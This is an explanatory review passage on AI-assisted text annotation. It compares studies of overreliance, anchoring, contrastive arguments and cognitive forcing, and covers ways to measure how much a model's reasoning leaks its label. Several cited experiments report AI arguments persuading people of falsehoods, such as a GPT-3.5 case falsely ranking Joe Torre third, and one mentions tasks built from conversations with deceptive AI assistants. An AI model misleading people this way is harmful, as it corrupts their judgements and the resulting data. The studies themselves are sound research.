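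Practice also complicates the study's headline result. The study combined the model's verdicts on the sentences it was confident about with a majority vote of people on the other 280. This combination was 91.3% accurate when the people saw evidence and 89.3% when they were unaided, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. But in this comparison the people who saw evidence worked later, and many had experience of the task. In the final wave, when everyone had had the chance to practise, the two combinations reached 90.5% and 90.3%. The benefit of sending the hard sentences to people lasted, but most of the extra gain from evidence disappeared.

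### Arguments for both sides

If a single argument can mislead people, also showing them the case against it might help them notice its faults. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. Half the claims were true, but other crowdworkers had written all of them to be deceptive.

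One group saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program chose. A second saw GPT-3.5's explanation of whether the claim was true, which stated a verdict and was right for 78% of claims. A third saw contrastive explanations, with an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false. A fourth saw the passages and the same explanation as the second group, and a fifth had no help. The table divides the claims by whether the second group's explanation was right.

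| Help | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Contrastive explanations largely prevented the harm from wrong explanations. But when the ordinary explanation was right, people were much less accurate with contrastive ones, because they had to work out which argument to believe. People given contrastive explanations did no better than people who only read the passages.

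According to their comments, participants went with whichever argument seemed more convincing in about 42% of cases. In another 27%, both arguments led to the same answer, often because the model had failed to argue the side it was given. For example, one false claim referred to "the only" surviving sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, and even the argument in favour mentioned more than one sled.

GPT-3.5 sometimes persuaded people of a falsehood. One claim put Joe Torre third among baseball managers for career wins, although he ranked fifth. The argument for the claim stated third place as a fact, and some people believed it. This is a problem for the method as models improve, because part of the benefit came from GPT-3.5's obvious difficulty in defending the wrong side. A model that writes better would leave fewer such clues.

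In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing people opposing cases neither helped them when the model was right nor harmed them when it was wrong, possibly because people ignored the cases. The two cases together were twice as long as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Shorter, better cases might have more effect.

This display was a simple form of AI debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Jain and colleagues report that earlier research found debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Otherwise, the judge gains little and extra rounds of argument add nothing.

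Showing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, is a less adversarial version of the same idea. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from science and logic puzzles to long reading passages and conversations with deceptive AI assistants. It used the questions where the model was least confident. On 122 of these, people shown the two answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model.

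Almost all of the clear benefit came from questions the model answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions where its main answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance, although following the model did not make people less accurate on those questions, on average, than they would have been without help. However, on 15 of the 191 questions in the full low-confidence set, neither suggested answer was correct and most people with help were wrong, while most people without help had been right. Some of these questions were subjective, such as which caption best suited a cartoon.

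People shown two answers may not give them equal attention. Xu and colleagues found cases in which people rejected the help even though the second suggestion was correct, and they suspect that people had anchored on the first. They did not vary the order to test this. A project that shows several arguments could at least randomise their order, so that any preference for the first would not always favour the same label.

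### Evidence beside a visible answer

Projects can show evidence alongside a label, as many commercial tools do when they give an answer with its sources. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of supporting information helps people check such an answer. They gave 162 crowdworkers details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong.

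One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, so the explanation often defended it, but for some wrong answers the model explained why they were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
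| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |

The last row can be calculated from the two above it. Accepting a right answer raises both acceptance and accuracy, but accepting a wrong one raises only acceptance. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

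People who saw explanations missed far more errors but accepted nearly every correct answer, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw paragraphs rejected about 16% of correct answers, compared with about 9% for those with the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. Acceptance rates differed most for answers that summarised or combined several parts of the article.

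Evidence can therefore help people catch errors even when the model's answer is visible. This weakens the case for always hiding the label in tasks with checkable sources. Irons and colleagues can't rule out that the visible answers influenced people, however, because they had no group that worked without seeing the model's answers.

The explanations may have done so much harm because their readers could not see the article. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), all 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its level of certainty and two evidence documents they could open on the same page. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third read no explanation. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

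Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants reported using the evidence in about 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. This suggests that an explanation is less dangerous when readers can easily check it. However, everyone saw a verdict, so the experiment did not test the effect of hiding it.

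People still opened all the documents less often when they had an explanation (55% to 57% of the time) than when they didn't (83%). The researchers had put the documents directly beside the AI's output. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to outside pages, and only about 10% to 28% did.

Showing people passages alongside an explanation does not reliably protect them from a wrong explanation, however. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given both were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong, compared with 54% for those given passages alone. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance. The ten passages also came to nearly 1,900 words, much more than most people would want to read to check a short explanation.

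Reading evidence takes time, even when people do it willingly. People spent an average of 2.53 minutes on each claim when shown passages and 1.01 minutes when shown an explanation. Over 10,000 items, that difference would add about 250 hours of work. Every kind of help that Jain and colleagues tested also slowed people down.

### When the text is the only evidence

In fact-checking, a quotation can help because it gives people information they did not have and because it exists independently of the model, so it can show that the model is wrong. Neither applies when an annotator labels the sentiment of "At least the train was only ten minutes late today", because the annotator already has the sentence and no web page can settle how it should be read.

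The fact-checking results therefore transfer best to annotation tasks in which information outside the item is relevant to the label. An earlier message, "Forty minutes late again", would give the annotator new information about the speaker. A guideline rule that counts softened complaints as negative would be even more useful, as would similar sentences that experts had already labelled. A model could find such material without adding an argument or a verdict. Its selection might still favour one label, for example if it showed the rule about complaints but left out a rule about relief.

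When there is no outside material to quote, the closest equivalent is highlighting words in the text itself. Highlighting can draw attention to a word such as "only" that an annotator has skimmed over. But it adds no information, and in Lai and Tan's study of detecting fake hotel reviews, highlighting without the program's answer helped people only slightly. It may work better for labelling sentiment, because most readers know what "at least" can imply, but few know which words indicate a fake review.

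*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment closer to text annotation. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text and marked the words that supported their judgement. One group had no AI help, one saw a recommendation, and one explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Two other groups saw a recommendation, one with an explanation and the other with a way to explore alternative interpretations.

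The experiment's main measures are useful for any comparison of this kind, because they separate skill from a general readiness to say "present". If H is the share of texts containing the theme that people mark as "present", F is the share of other texts that they mark as "present", and Z converts a proportion to its position on a standard normal curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

decision criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

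Suppose that annotators without help report a theme in 80% of the texts that contain it and 20% of those that don't. Their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.68 and their response bias (c) is 0. With highlighted words, they report the theme in 90% of the texts that contain it and 34% of those that don't. Their d′ is almost the same, at 1.69, but c falls to about −0.43, which means they are readier to report the theme but no better at recognising it. If half the texts contain the theme, accuracy barely changes, from 80% to 78%, but the share of texts labelled with the theme rises from 50% to 62%. A project that checked only accuracy would probably miss this change.

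The counterpart to opposing arguments is one argument for each label. For the train sentence, a model might write:

- **Positive:** "At least" and "only" present a short delay as a relief.
- **Negative:** The speaker complains of a delay and implies that worse ones are normal.
- **Neutral:** The sentence reports how late the train was and names no feeling.

This display includes an argument for each label, so it doesn't favour one by omission, and it could alert an annotator to a reading they had missed. But the annotator has no independent way to decide between the arguments. In the Joe Torre example, someone could look up his ranking. Here all three arguments describe the same words accurately, so an annotator without a clear rule may choose the best-written one, as many participants in Si and colleagues' experiment chose the more convincing side. Palta and colleagues also found that arguments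 alone changed people's common-sense ratings, which is another reason for caution.

Earlier research on debate supports the same conclusion, because a model arguing about a sentence has no private information about it. Its arguments could still help an annotator who reads carelessly or doesn't know an idiom, but careful annotators would probably gain less than people who need facts from the web.

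The format also becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. Arguing for and against each of the 20 or 41 themes that Schroeder and colleagues used would take 40 or 82 arguments per excerpt. The model could argue only for the most likely themes, but annotators would then be seeing a shortlist of its suggested labels again.

When a sentence has no single correct label, researchers would have to compare the spread of labels with the spread from unaided annotators. If half of a group reads the train sentence as positive and half as negative, balanced arguments might preserve that split, or they might lead everyone to choose "neutral" because both readings now seem reasonable. The second outcome would raise agreement, but the dataset would no longer show how people read the sentence on their own.

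## Having annotators decide before they see any help

Hiding the label, quoting evidence and arguing for both sides are all meant to make help less leading. Another view is that timing matters more than content. If annotators label the sentence about the late train before they see any help, the help can't influence that first label. Changing how the help is displayed can't guarantee this, since even highlighted words may favour one reading. But if annotators can revise their first label, the help may still pull them towards the model's errors, or they may keep a wrong answer when the model is right.

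Some projects show help after a first answer and let annotators revise, as ReasonScaffold did with its two passes. A project could instead put the help behind a button, so that annotators see it only if they ask. The strictest version gives annotators no help. The project collects the model's labels separately, then either compares them with the annotators' labels or accepts them where the model is confident and leaves the other items to people.

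### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested delayed help and help on request. They call both "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. They showed 199 crowdworkers pictures of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrate to remove, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options.

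A simulated AI recommended ingredient replacements and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate and flavour. It was right on nine of every twelve questions. On the other three it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and recommended replacing one that had little.

Two ordinary designs showed the recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs showed the same recommendation and explanation, one after a 30-second wait, one after the participant had given their own answer, and one only when the participant clicked a button. Another design had no AI. Each participant used two designs.

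| | No AI | Help at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing did not improve overall performance either. Since a quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong, the figures imply that forcing lowered the share of right ingredients from about 72% to 67% when the AI was correct, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong.

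The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. It also suggests that many people who answer correctly on their own will give up that answer when a machine gives a different one.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

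The benefit was clearest among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thinking. They removed the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time without forcing and 57% of the time with it. For the other half, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. But the first half liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, so a project that adopts such a design may annoy the annotators who gain most from it.

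Help on request also doesn't reach annotators who are confidently wrong, because people ask when they feel unsure. Annotators who want to finish quickly can ask for help on every item. Labels given without asking for help are free of the model's influence on that item, but they come mostly from items that seemed easy, so they can't replace a full set of unaided labels.

### Who should go first

The experiment most favourable to judging first used trainee teachers. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainees to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI recommendation, after seeing it, or without AI. For each of 12 scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons, and an answer was correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. In one scenario,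 a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

| | Judged first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

This task resembles annotation in that people had to interpret a short text and decide which details mattered. Judging first protected them from bad advice and did not clearly make them do worse when the advice was good, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss. People who had judged first still abandoned a correct answer in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice.

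Half of the recommendations were misleading, so caution helped more than it usually would. If people responded in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, judging first would raise overall accuracy only from about 63.3% to 64.0%.

Experienced specialists may have the opposite problem and barely use the help. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

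The AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be similar, so a jump in how often radiologists reported findings at the threshold suggests that the radiologists were responding to the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points for those who saw the AI's output immediately and 11 for those who diagnosed first. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

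The radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's answer changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. They were slightly more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right, so overall accuracy was almost the same (90% against 91%). They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

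In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), seventy doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85% on average. Those who made their own assessment first averaged 75% before they saw its output and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant overall, but doctors who consulted the model first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

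The model had instructions to comment on where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, which may be why these doctors revised more readily than the radiologists. The trial did not test the effect of these comments separately.

It also revealed a problem with showing the model a person's first answer. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment, but its list still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where it had been shown them, compared with 3% of matched cases where it had not. An annotation project should therefore generate the model's reasoning without giving it the annotator's label. Otherwise an annotator who chose "neutral" for the train sentence may get a well-written argument for that label.

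### Attachment to a first answer

The radiologists' reluctance to revise is common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets of human decisions made with and without AI. People who first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while those who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. People's own first answers may have acted as anchors, as they did for Tversky and Kahneman's students.

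Some of this resistance is sensible, because people who feel sure are often right. But confidence seems to add to resistance beyond that. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right.

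Model output can also have less influence when people have already seen other information. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading a description, again after reading either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and a third time after reading the other. Whichever source they read first anchored their ratings. Reviews could still change people's minds when read second, but AI summaries had much less effect. The study was about shopping, but it suggests that showing a model's reasoning late may reduce its benefits as well as its harms.

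In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, participants who answered before seeing any help learned little, which suggests that people may not think any harder even when they revise their answers.

### Keeping the model's labels separate

Berger and colleagues propose avoiding advice altogether. A person and a model label each item independently. If they agree, the project accepts the label, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the model's answer breaks the tie. With two possible labels and independent errors, the accuracy of this procedure is

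accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m

where p is the accuracy of each person and m is the model's. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the model is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 75% of the time and the model 85%, the result is about 88%, and 32.5% of items need a second person.

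Berger and colleagues calculated how this procedure would have worked on their ten datasets by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI. On all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The datasets included the sentiment of book and beer reviews, though the advantage for beer reviews was too uncertain to rely on. The comparison slightly favours the procedure, because it used a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, while advice went to one person.

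The procedure works mainly because the second person has no earlier answer to defend. When the model was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the model 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted correct advice. When the model was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the model's answer only 47% of the time. The same items are often hard for both people and models, so their errors are not really independent.

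The model still affects the dataset when annotators label subjective items independently. If two people label each item, the model's choice becomes the combined label whenever either of them agrees with it. If 40% of people read a sentence the way the model does, that reading is chosen 64% of the time. The combined label is therefore not a record of what most people thought, though the separate human labels are still worth keeping.

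### WhoSaidIt

The language-learning company Duolingo combined unaided labelling with expert review in *WhoSaidIt*. It started with about 195,000 short texts that staff had labelled under broad guidelines. A model labelled a selection of these, and the researchers chose a smaller set to relabel. In about two-thirds of that set, the model's label differed from the old one. One annotator for each of 11 languages then relabelled the texts without seeing the model's output.

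A senior expert then checked random samples and some items on which the annotator and the model disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

Having annotators decide before they see any help protects their first judgement on each item, but the model can still influence the dataset in other ways. The researchers had used GPT-4o to find patterns in the old labels and suggest clearer rules, which language experts reviewed and turned into guidelines. Annotators who never saw the model's answer to an item therefore still applied rules it had helped to shape.

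The expert review can also favour the model. Each attribute had only two possible labels, so whenever the expert changed an annotator's label that disagreed with the model's, the new label matched the model's. Only the random checks could catch errors that the annotator and the model shared. Any project that reviews disagreements should therefore also check a random sample of agreements.

*WhoSaidIt* does not show whether this order reduced anchoring, because no group of annotators saw the model's output first. It also had only one annotator per language, so it could not measure agreement between annotators.

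### The influence of earlier items

Labels can be biased even if annotators never see a model's output. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, studied how the first reviews people read affect their scores for later ones. Across 17 experiments, 1,640 annotators scored the sentiment of food or hotel reviews from 1 to 5. On average, they scored later reviews lower after very positive opening reviews and higher after very negative ones.

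The researchers call this anchoring, but the effect comes from earlier items rather than suggested answers. The scores also moved away from the opening reviews, whereas a suggested label moves people's answers towards it.

Their remedy was to have annotators start with three chosen reviews and to discard those scores. The first review was neither very positive nor very negative, the second was very negative, and the third was close to neutral. They measured error as the distance from a large group's average score, minus the smallest distance possible with whole-number scores. On the main set of food reviews, the error was 0.58 with no starting reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.47 with the chosen ones. For hotel reviews, choosing the starting reviews by the same rules reduced the error from 0.21 to 0.16.

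These results show that outside influences can affect annotators' first labels even when they have no help. A project that compares first and second passes should therefore at least vary the order of items between annotators, so that the same opening items do not affect everyone. The results do not show whether deciding first would protect annotators from the influence of a model's label or reasoning.

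### Costs and record-keeping

Answering first need not take much longer if the help follows immediately. The radiologists averaged 191 seconds per image when they diagnosed first and 189 when they saw the AI's output at once. The doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they didn't, a difference that was not significant. But X-rays and medical cases take minutes to study, so a quick look at the AI's output adds little. For short texts, a second look could take up a large share of the total time. If it takes 15 seconds, it adds about 42 hours per 10,000 items.

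Showing help after each item also makes later first answers less independent of the model. By the fortieth sentence, an annotator has seen the model's reasoning about 39 others and may have started to draw the boundary of "neutral" where the model does. Having annotators label every item before they see any help avoids this, but they then have to reread every item. Showing help only for items where the first label differs from the model's, plus a random sample of the rest, reduces the rereading.

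Annotators who revise after seeing the same help no longer give independent labels, so projects should store both passes instead of overwriting the first, together with the exact help each annotator saw. Some uses need the first pass:

| Use | Labels to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring agreement between annotators | First | Shared help can make their labels match |
| Testing a model | First | Help can pull the labels towards the model's answers |
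| Recording how people read a text | First | Revision may remove real differences |
| Finding out whether help did good or harm | Both | The final label does not show what the person thought before |
| Training a model on a task with correct answers | Final, if they prove more accurate | Good help may have corrected mistakes |

A project that can't make two passes over every item could collect unaided labels for a random sample. A sample of only the items on which people and the model disagree would be misleading, because those items are likely to be harder than the rest.

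## Whether reasoning without a label still anchors annotators

Asking annotators to decide first protects their first label from anchoring, but not the label they give after reading the model's reasoning. For that later label, hiding the model's answer helps only if the reasoning doesn't reveal it. Written explanations usually do, and one-sided reasons may sway people even when they can't tell what the model's answer was. In an experiment with 964 people, some participants followed wrong advice more often when they saw only the explanation than when they also saw the recommendation.

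### How reasoning gives the label away

A model that has labelled "At least the train was only ten minutes late today" as negative might write any of these texts, none of which contains the word "negative".

| Reasoning | Text |
|---|---|
| Balanced | "'At least' and 'only' compare today with worse days. Speakers use such comparisons to express relief, and also to complain about a service that is usually late." |
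| Argued | "'At least' and 'only' look positive, but speakers often use them to soften a complaint, and the comparison implies that delays are routine." |
| Selective | "'Late' reports a fault in the service. 'At least' implies that longer delays are common on this line." |

Anyone who reads the argued version can name the label, because it dismisses the positive reading. The selective version contains two fair statements and no argument, but it still points to "negative" because it leaves out the relief. Deleting label words would not stop either version from suggesting a label.

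The objection to hiding the label is that annotators will usually infer it from the reasoning. Reasoning is supposed to explain why the model chose its label, and the better it does so, the easier the label is to infer. The balanced version of the reasoning avoids this problem, but only because it comments on the sentence without explaining the model's judgement. Annotators learn from it which words matter but get no help in weighing them.

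*AnnoLLM* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an early labelling system, had the same overlap between explanations and answers. The researchers gave ChatGPT examples with their correct labels and asked it to explain each label. They then put the explained examples into the prompt for another model, which judged whether search queries matched keywords. No human annotators read the explanations. Each explained example ended with a sentence stating the answer, and removing that sentence barely changed the second model's accuracy (75.4% against 75.6%). The researchers attribute this to the explanations already containing the answer.

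### Two accounts of anchoring

Psychologists have two main explanations of anchoring, and they differ on whether hiding the label should work.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away until they reach an answer that seems acceptable, and stop too soon. On this account, an annotator who sees the label "negative" starts from it and needs a reason to choose another. Without a label on the screen, the annotator has no starting point, so anchoring should disappear unless the annotator infers the label from the reasoning.

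Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility, in 1997. They argued that a person asked whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres first considers whether it might be that tall, which brings to mind whatever suggests a tall building. Those thoughts are still fresh when the person estimates the height. In one of their experiments, a question about the gate's height influenced later estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have influenced both estimates equally.

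If selective accessibility is right, a suggested label influences annotators through the reasons it brings to mind. The label "negative" makes them look for signs of complaint, and those signs then dominate the decision. One-sided reasoning supplies the same signs directly, so it should pull annotators towards "negative" even if they never wonder which label the model chose.

| What the annotator sees | Insufficient adjustment predicts | Selective accessibility predicts |
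|---|---|---|
| A label without reasons | A pull | A pull |
| One-sided reasons that reveal the label | A pull | A pull |
| One-sided reasons that don't reveal the label | No pull | A pull |
| Balanced reasons | No pull | Little or no pull |

The accounts differ only on one-sided reasons that don't reveal the label, such as reasoning that focuses on a speaker's distrust of officials when several themes on the list concern distrust. Researchers could write two one-sided texts for each item, one that reveals the label and one that doesn't, and randomly assign annotators to them. Removing clues to the model's label would be enough to prevent the shift if annotators' labels shifted only when they could identify it, but projects would need balanced reasoning if the labels shifted either way.

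The common-sense ratings that Palta and colleagues collected don't show whether reasoning without a label anchors annotators, because the model's arguments included explicit verdicts that an answer was plausible or implausible. Readers could have anchored on the verdict or been persuaded by the reasons. Longer arguments had little more effect than shorter ones.

Palta and colleagues also report that initial ratings had a "strong anchoring effect", because ratings that started higher changed less favourably after an argument. This isn't evidence of anchoring, because different people gave the initial and later ratings, so nobody had an earlier rating of their own to stick to. Each initial rating was also an average from only five people, so regression to the mean could produce the same pattern.

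### Considering the opposite

If one-sided reasons cause anchoring, thinking about the other side should weaken it. Psychologists call this "considering the opposite". In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with firm views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Telling them to be fair did little, but they became less one-sided when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested the idea on anchoring in 2000. They gave car experts a suggested price for a used car and then asked them to value it. The price influenced the experts less if they gave arguments against it before valuing the car.

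An annotator could note the best reason for another label before choosing. Hiding the model's label makes this harder, because annotators have to guess which label to argue against. They could instead argue against the label they prefer, which might also make them less attached to their first answer.

A model can supply the opposing case, though readers then do less of the reasoning themselves. When Palta and colleagues showed people an argument on each side, the results fell roughly between those for the two arguments alone. A favourable argument alone had raised ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point. With both arguments, those ratings rose by only 0.05 on one set of questions and fell by 0.17 on the other. Ratings of correct answers still fell by 0.75 and 0.65, more than half the drop that the opposing argument caused alone.

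*Confirmation bias* (2025) found that, on questions where a model guessed wrong, people who saw its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who saw no arguments. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a planned test, but it agrees with the finding by Si and colleagues that opposing arguments protect people from a model's errors.

### Measuring label leakage

Projects can test how much their reasoning reveals before they show it to annotators. One group of readers sees only the items and guesses which label the model chose. Another group sees the same items with the model's reasoning. Then

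label leakage = share guessed correctly with item and reasoning − share guessed correctly with item alone

If readers correctly guess 65% of the model's labels from the items alone and 93% when they also see the reasoning, leakage is 28 percentage points. That is 80% of the 35-point improvement that was possible.

The group without reasoning is essential because readers can guess the model's label from a clear sentence alone. Reasoning that confirms such a label reveals little more, so the sample needs many ambiguous items and a mix of labels. If 97% of utterances were neutral, as the agreement figures from Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava may imply, readers could always guess "neutral" and leakage could not exceed three percentage points.

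This test comes from research on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calculated the same difference with a small language model as the observer. The paper uses "leakage" more narrowly, for explanations that let the observer predict the output without seeing the item. One explanation in its data, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", reveals the answer "exhaustion".

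Their leakage-adjusted score, LAS, separates the explanations that leak in this sense from those that don't:

LAS = ½ × (average gain where the explanation leaks + average gain where it doesn't)

The gain is again the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten raise it by 4. The ordinary average is 27.4 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally and gives 17, so a model can't get a high score just by restating its answers. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, but it is the fault to look for in a project that hides labels, so the simple difference is more useful there than LAS.

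In their data, explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and about 97% of the time for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers also trained models to write explanations that helped the observer without leaking the answer, but one model's explanations still leaked it 75.2% of the time, down from 85.6%.

Automated checks can miss leaks that people notice. Three of the researchers tried to identify the output from the explanation alone for 600 explanations. They succeeded in 428 cases, compared with 386 for the language model. Those included 87 (41%) of the 214 cases where the language model failed. Current models would probably miss fewer, but a project should still test its reasoning on some human readers.

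Crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the label, and leakage predicted their ratings better than any other measure of the observer's success. A project that picks the style of reasoning its annotators find most helpful could therefore end up with the style that reveals the label most often.

Newer measures try to separate useful content from giveaways. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much label-relevant information an explanation adds beyond the item and the label. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, go further, partly because LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks. Their method has three steps:

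1. A small program learns to predict the label from the explanation alone, and the researchers mark the words it relies on.
2. A language model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible label.
3. A second program learns to predict the label from the item and explanation while ignoring whatever changes between the rewrites.

The score is how much more log probability this program gives the label, on average, than a program that sees only the item. If the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, an informative explanation would be that people can ride horses, while a leaking one would just give the answer. Without the correction, relevant facts scored .12 and bare answers scored .67. With it, the facts scored about the same and the bare answers fell to .04. GPT-4's explanations fell from .50 to .28, which suggests that a good part of their apparent value came from leaking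 the answer.

The first of these steps could help annotation projects find revealing words, such as "complaint" in the argued version of the train reasoning. Removing those words is less promising, because Jiang and colleagues note that simply masking them doesn't work for evaluating free text, and the selective version would still favour "negative" even with no revealing words in it.

Language models are inexpensive readers for a leakage test, but they can distort it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that when labels have meaningful names, a model reader may just do the task itself. With no explanations or examples, readers matched more than 70% of another model's labels on several datasets. The researchers then replaced the names with codes such as "Class_1", which the readers had to decode from examples and explanations. The explanations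 that scored best simply named the class behind each code.

Poché and colleagues recommend using several reader models, adding extra items that the labelling model got wrong, and including a baseline that deliberately reveals the model's answer. In annotation, that baseline could be the same reasoning with the label written at the end. If readers guess 95% of labels with the baseline and 93% without the written label, removing it does little to hide the model's answer.

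A leakage test also can't measure how much the reasoning will sway annotators, and language models' reactions to it are a poor guide to people's. In the ratings collected by Palta and colleagues, an argument against a correct answer lowered the scores given by OpenAI's models by about 1.7 points and those given by people by 1.1 to 1.4.

### The exercise experiments

To find out how explanations affect decisions, researchers have to include some wrong advice, which Gajos and Mamykina's meal experiments did not. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) included wrong advice in a task about exercise. Participants chose the more suitable of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person, such as Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. A kinesiology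 expert had decided which set was better.

A simulated AI gave participants either a recommendation with an explanation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", or the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, the AI might say that running makes the person work as hard as they can. Participants could catch the error only by noticing that the fact didn't address the person's goal, not by checking whether it was true. Annotators would likewise have to notice what the selective reasoning about the train leaves out.

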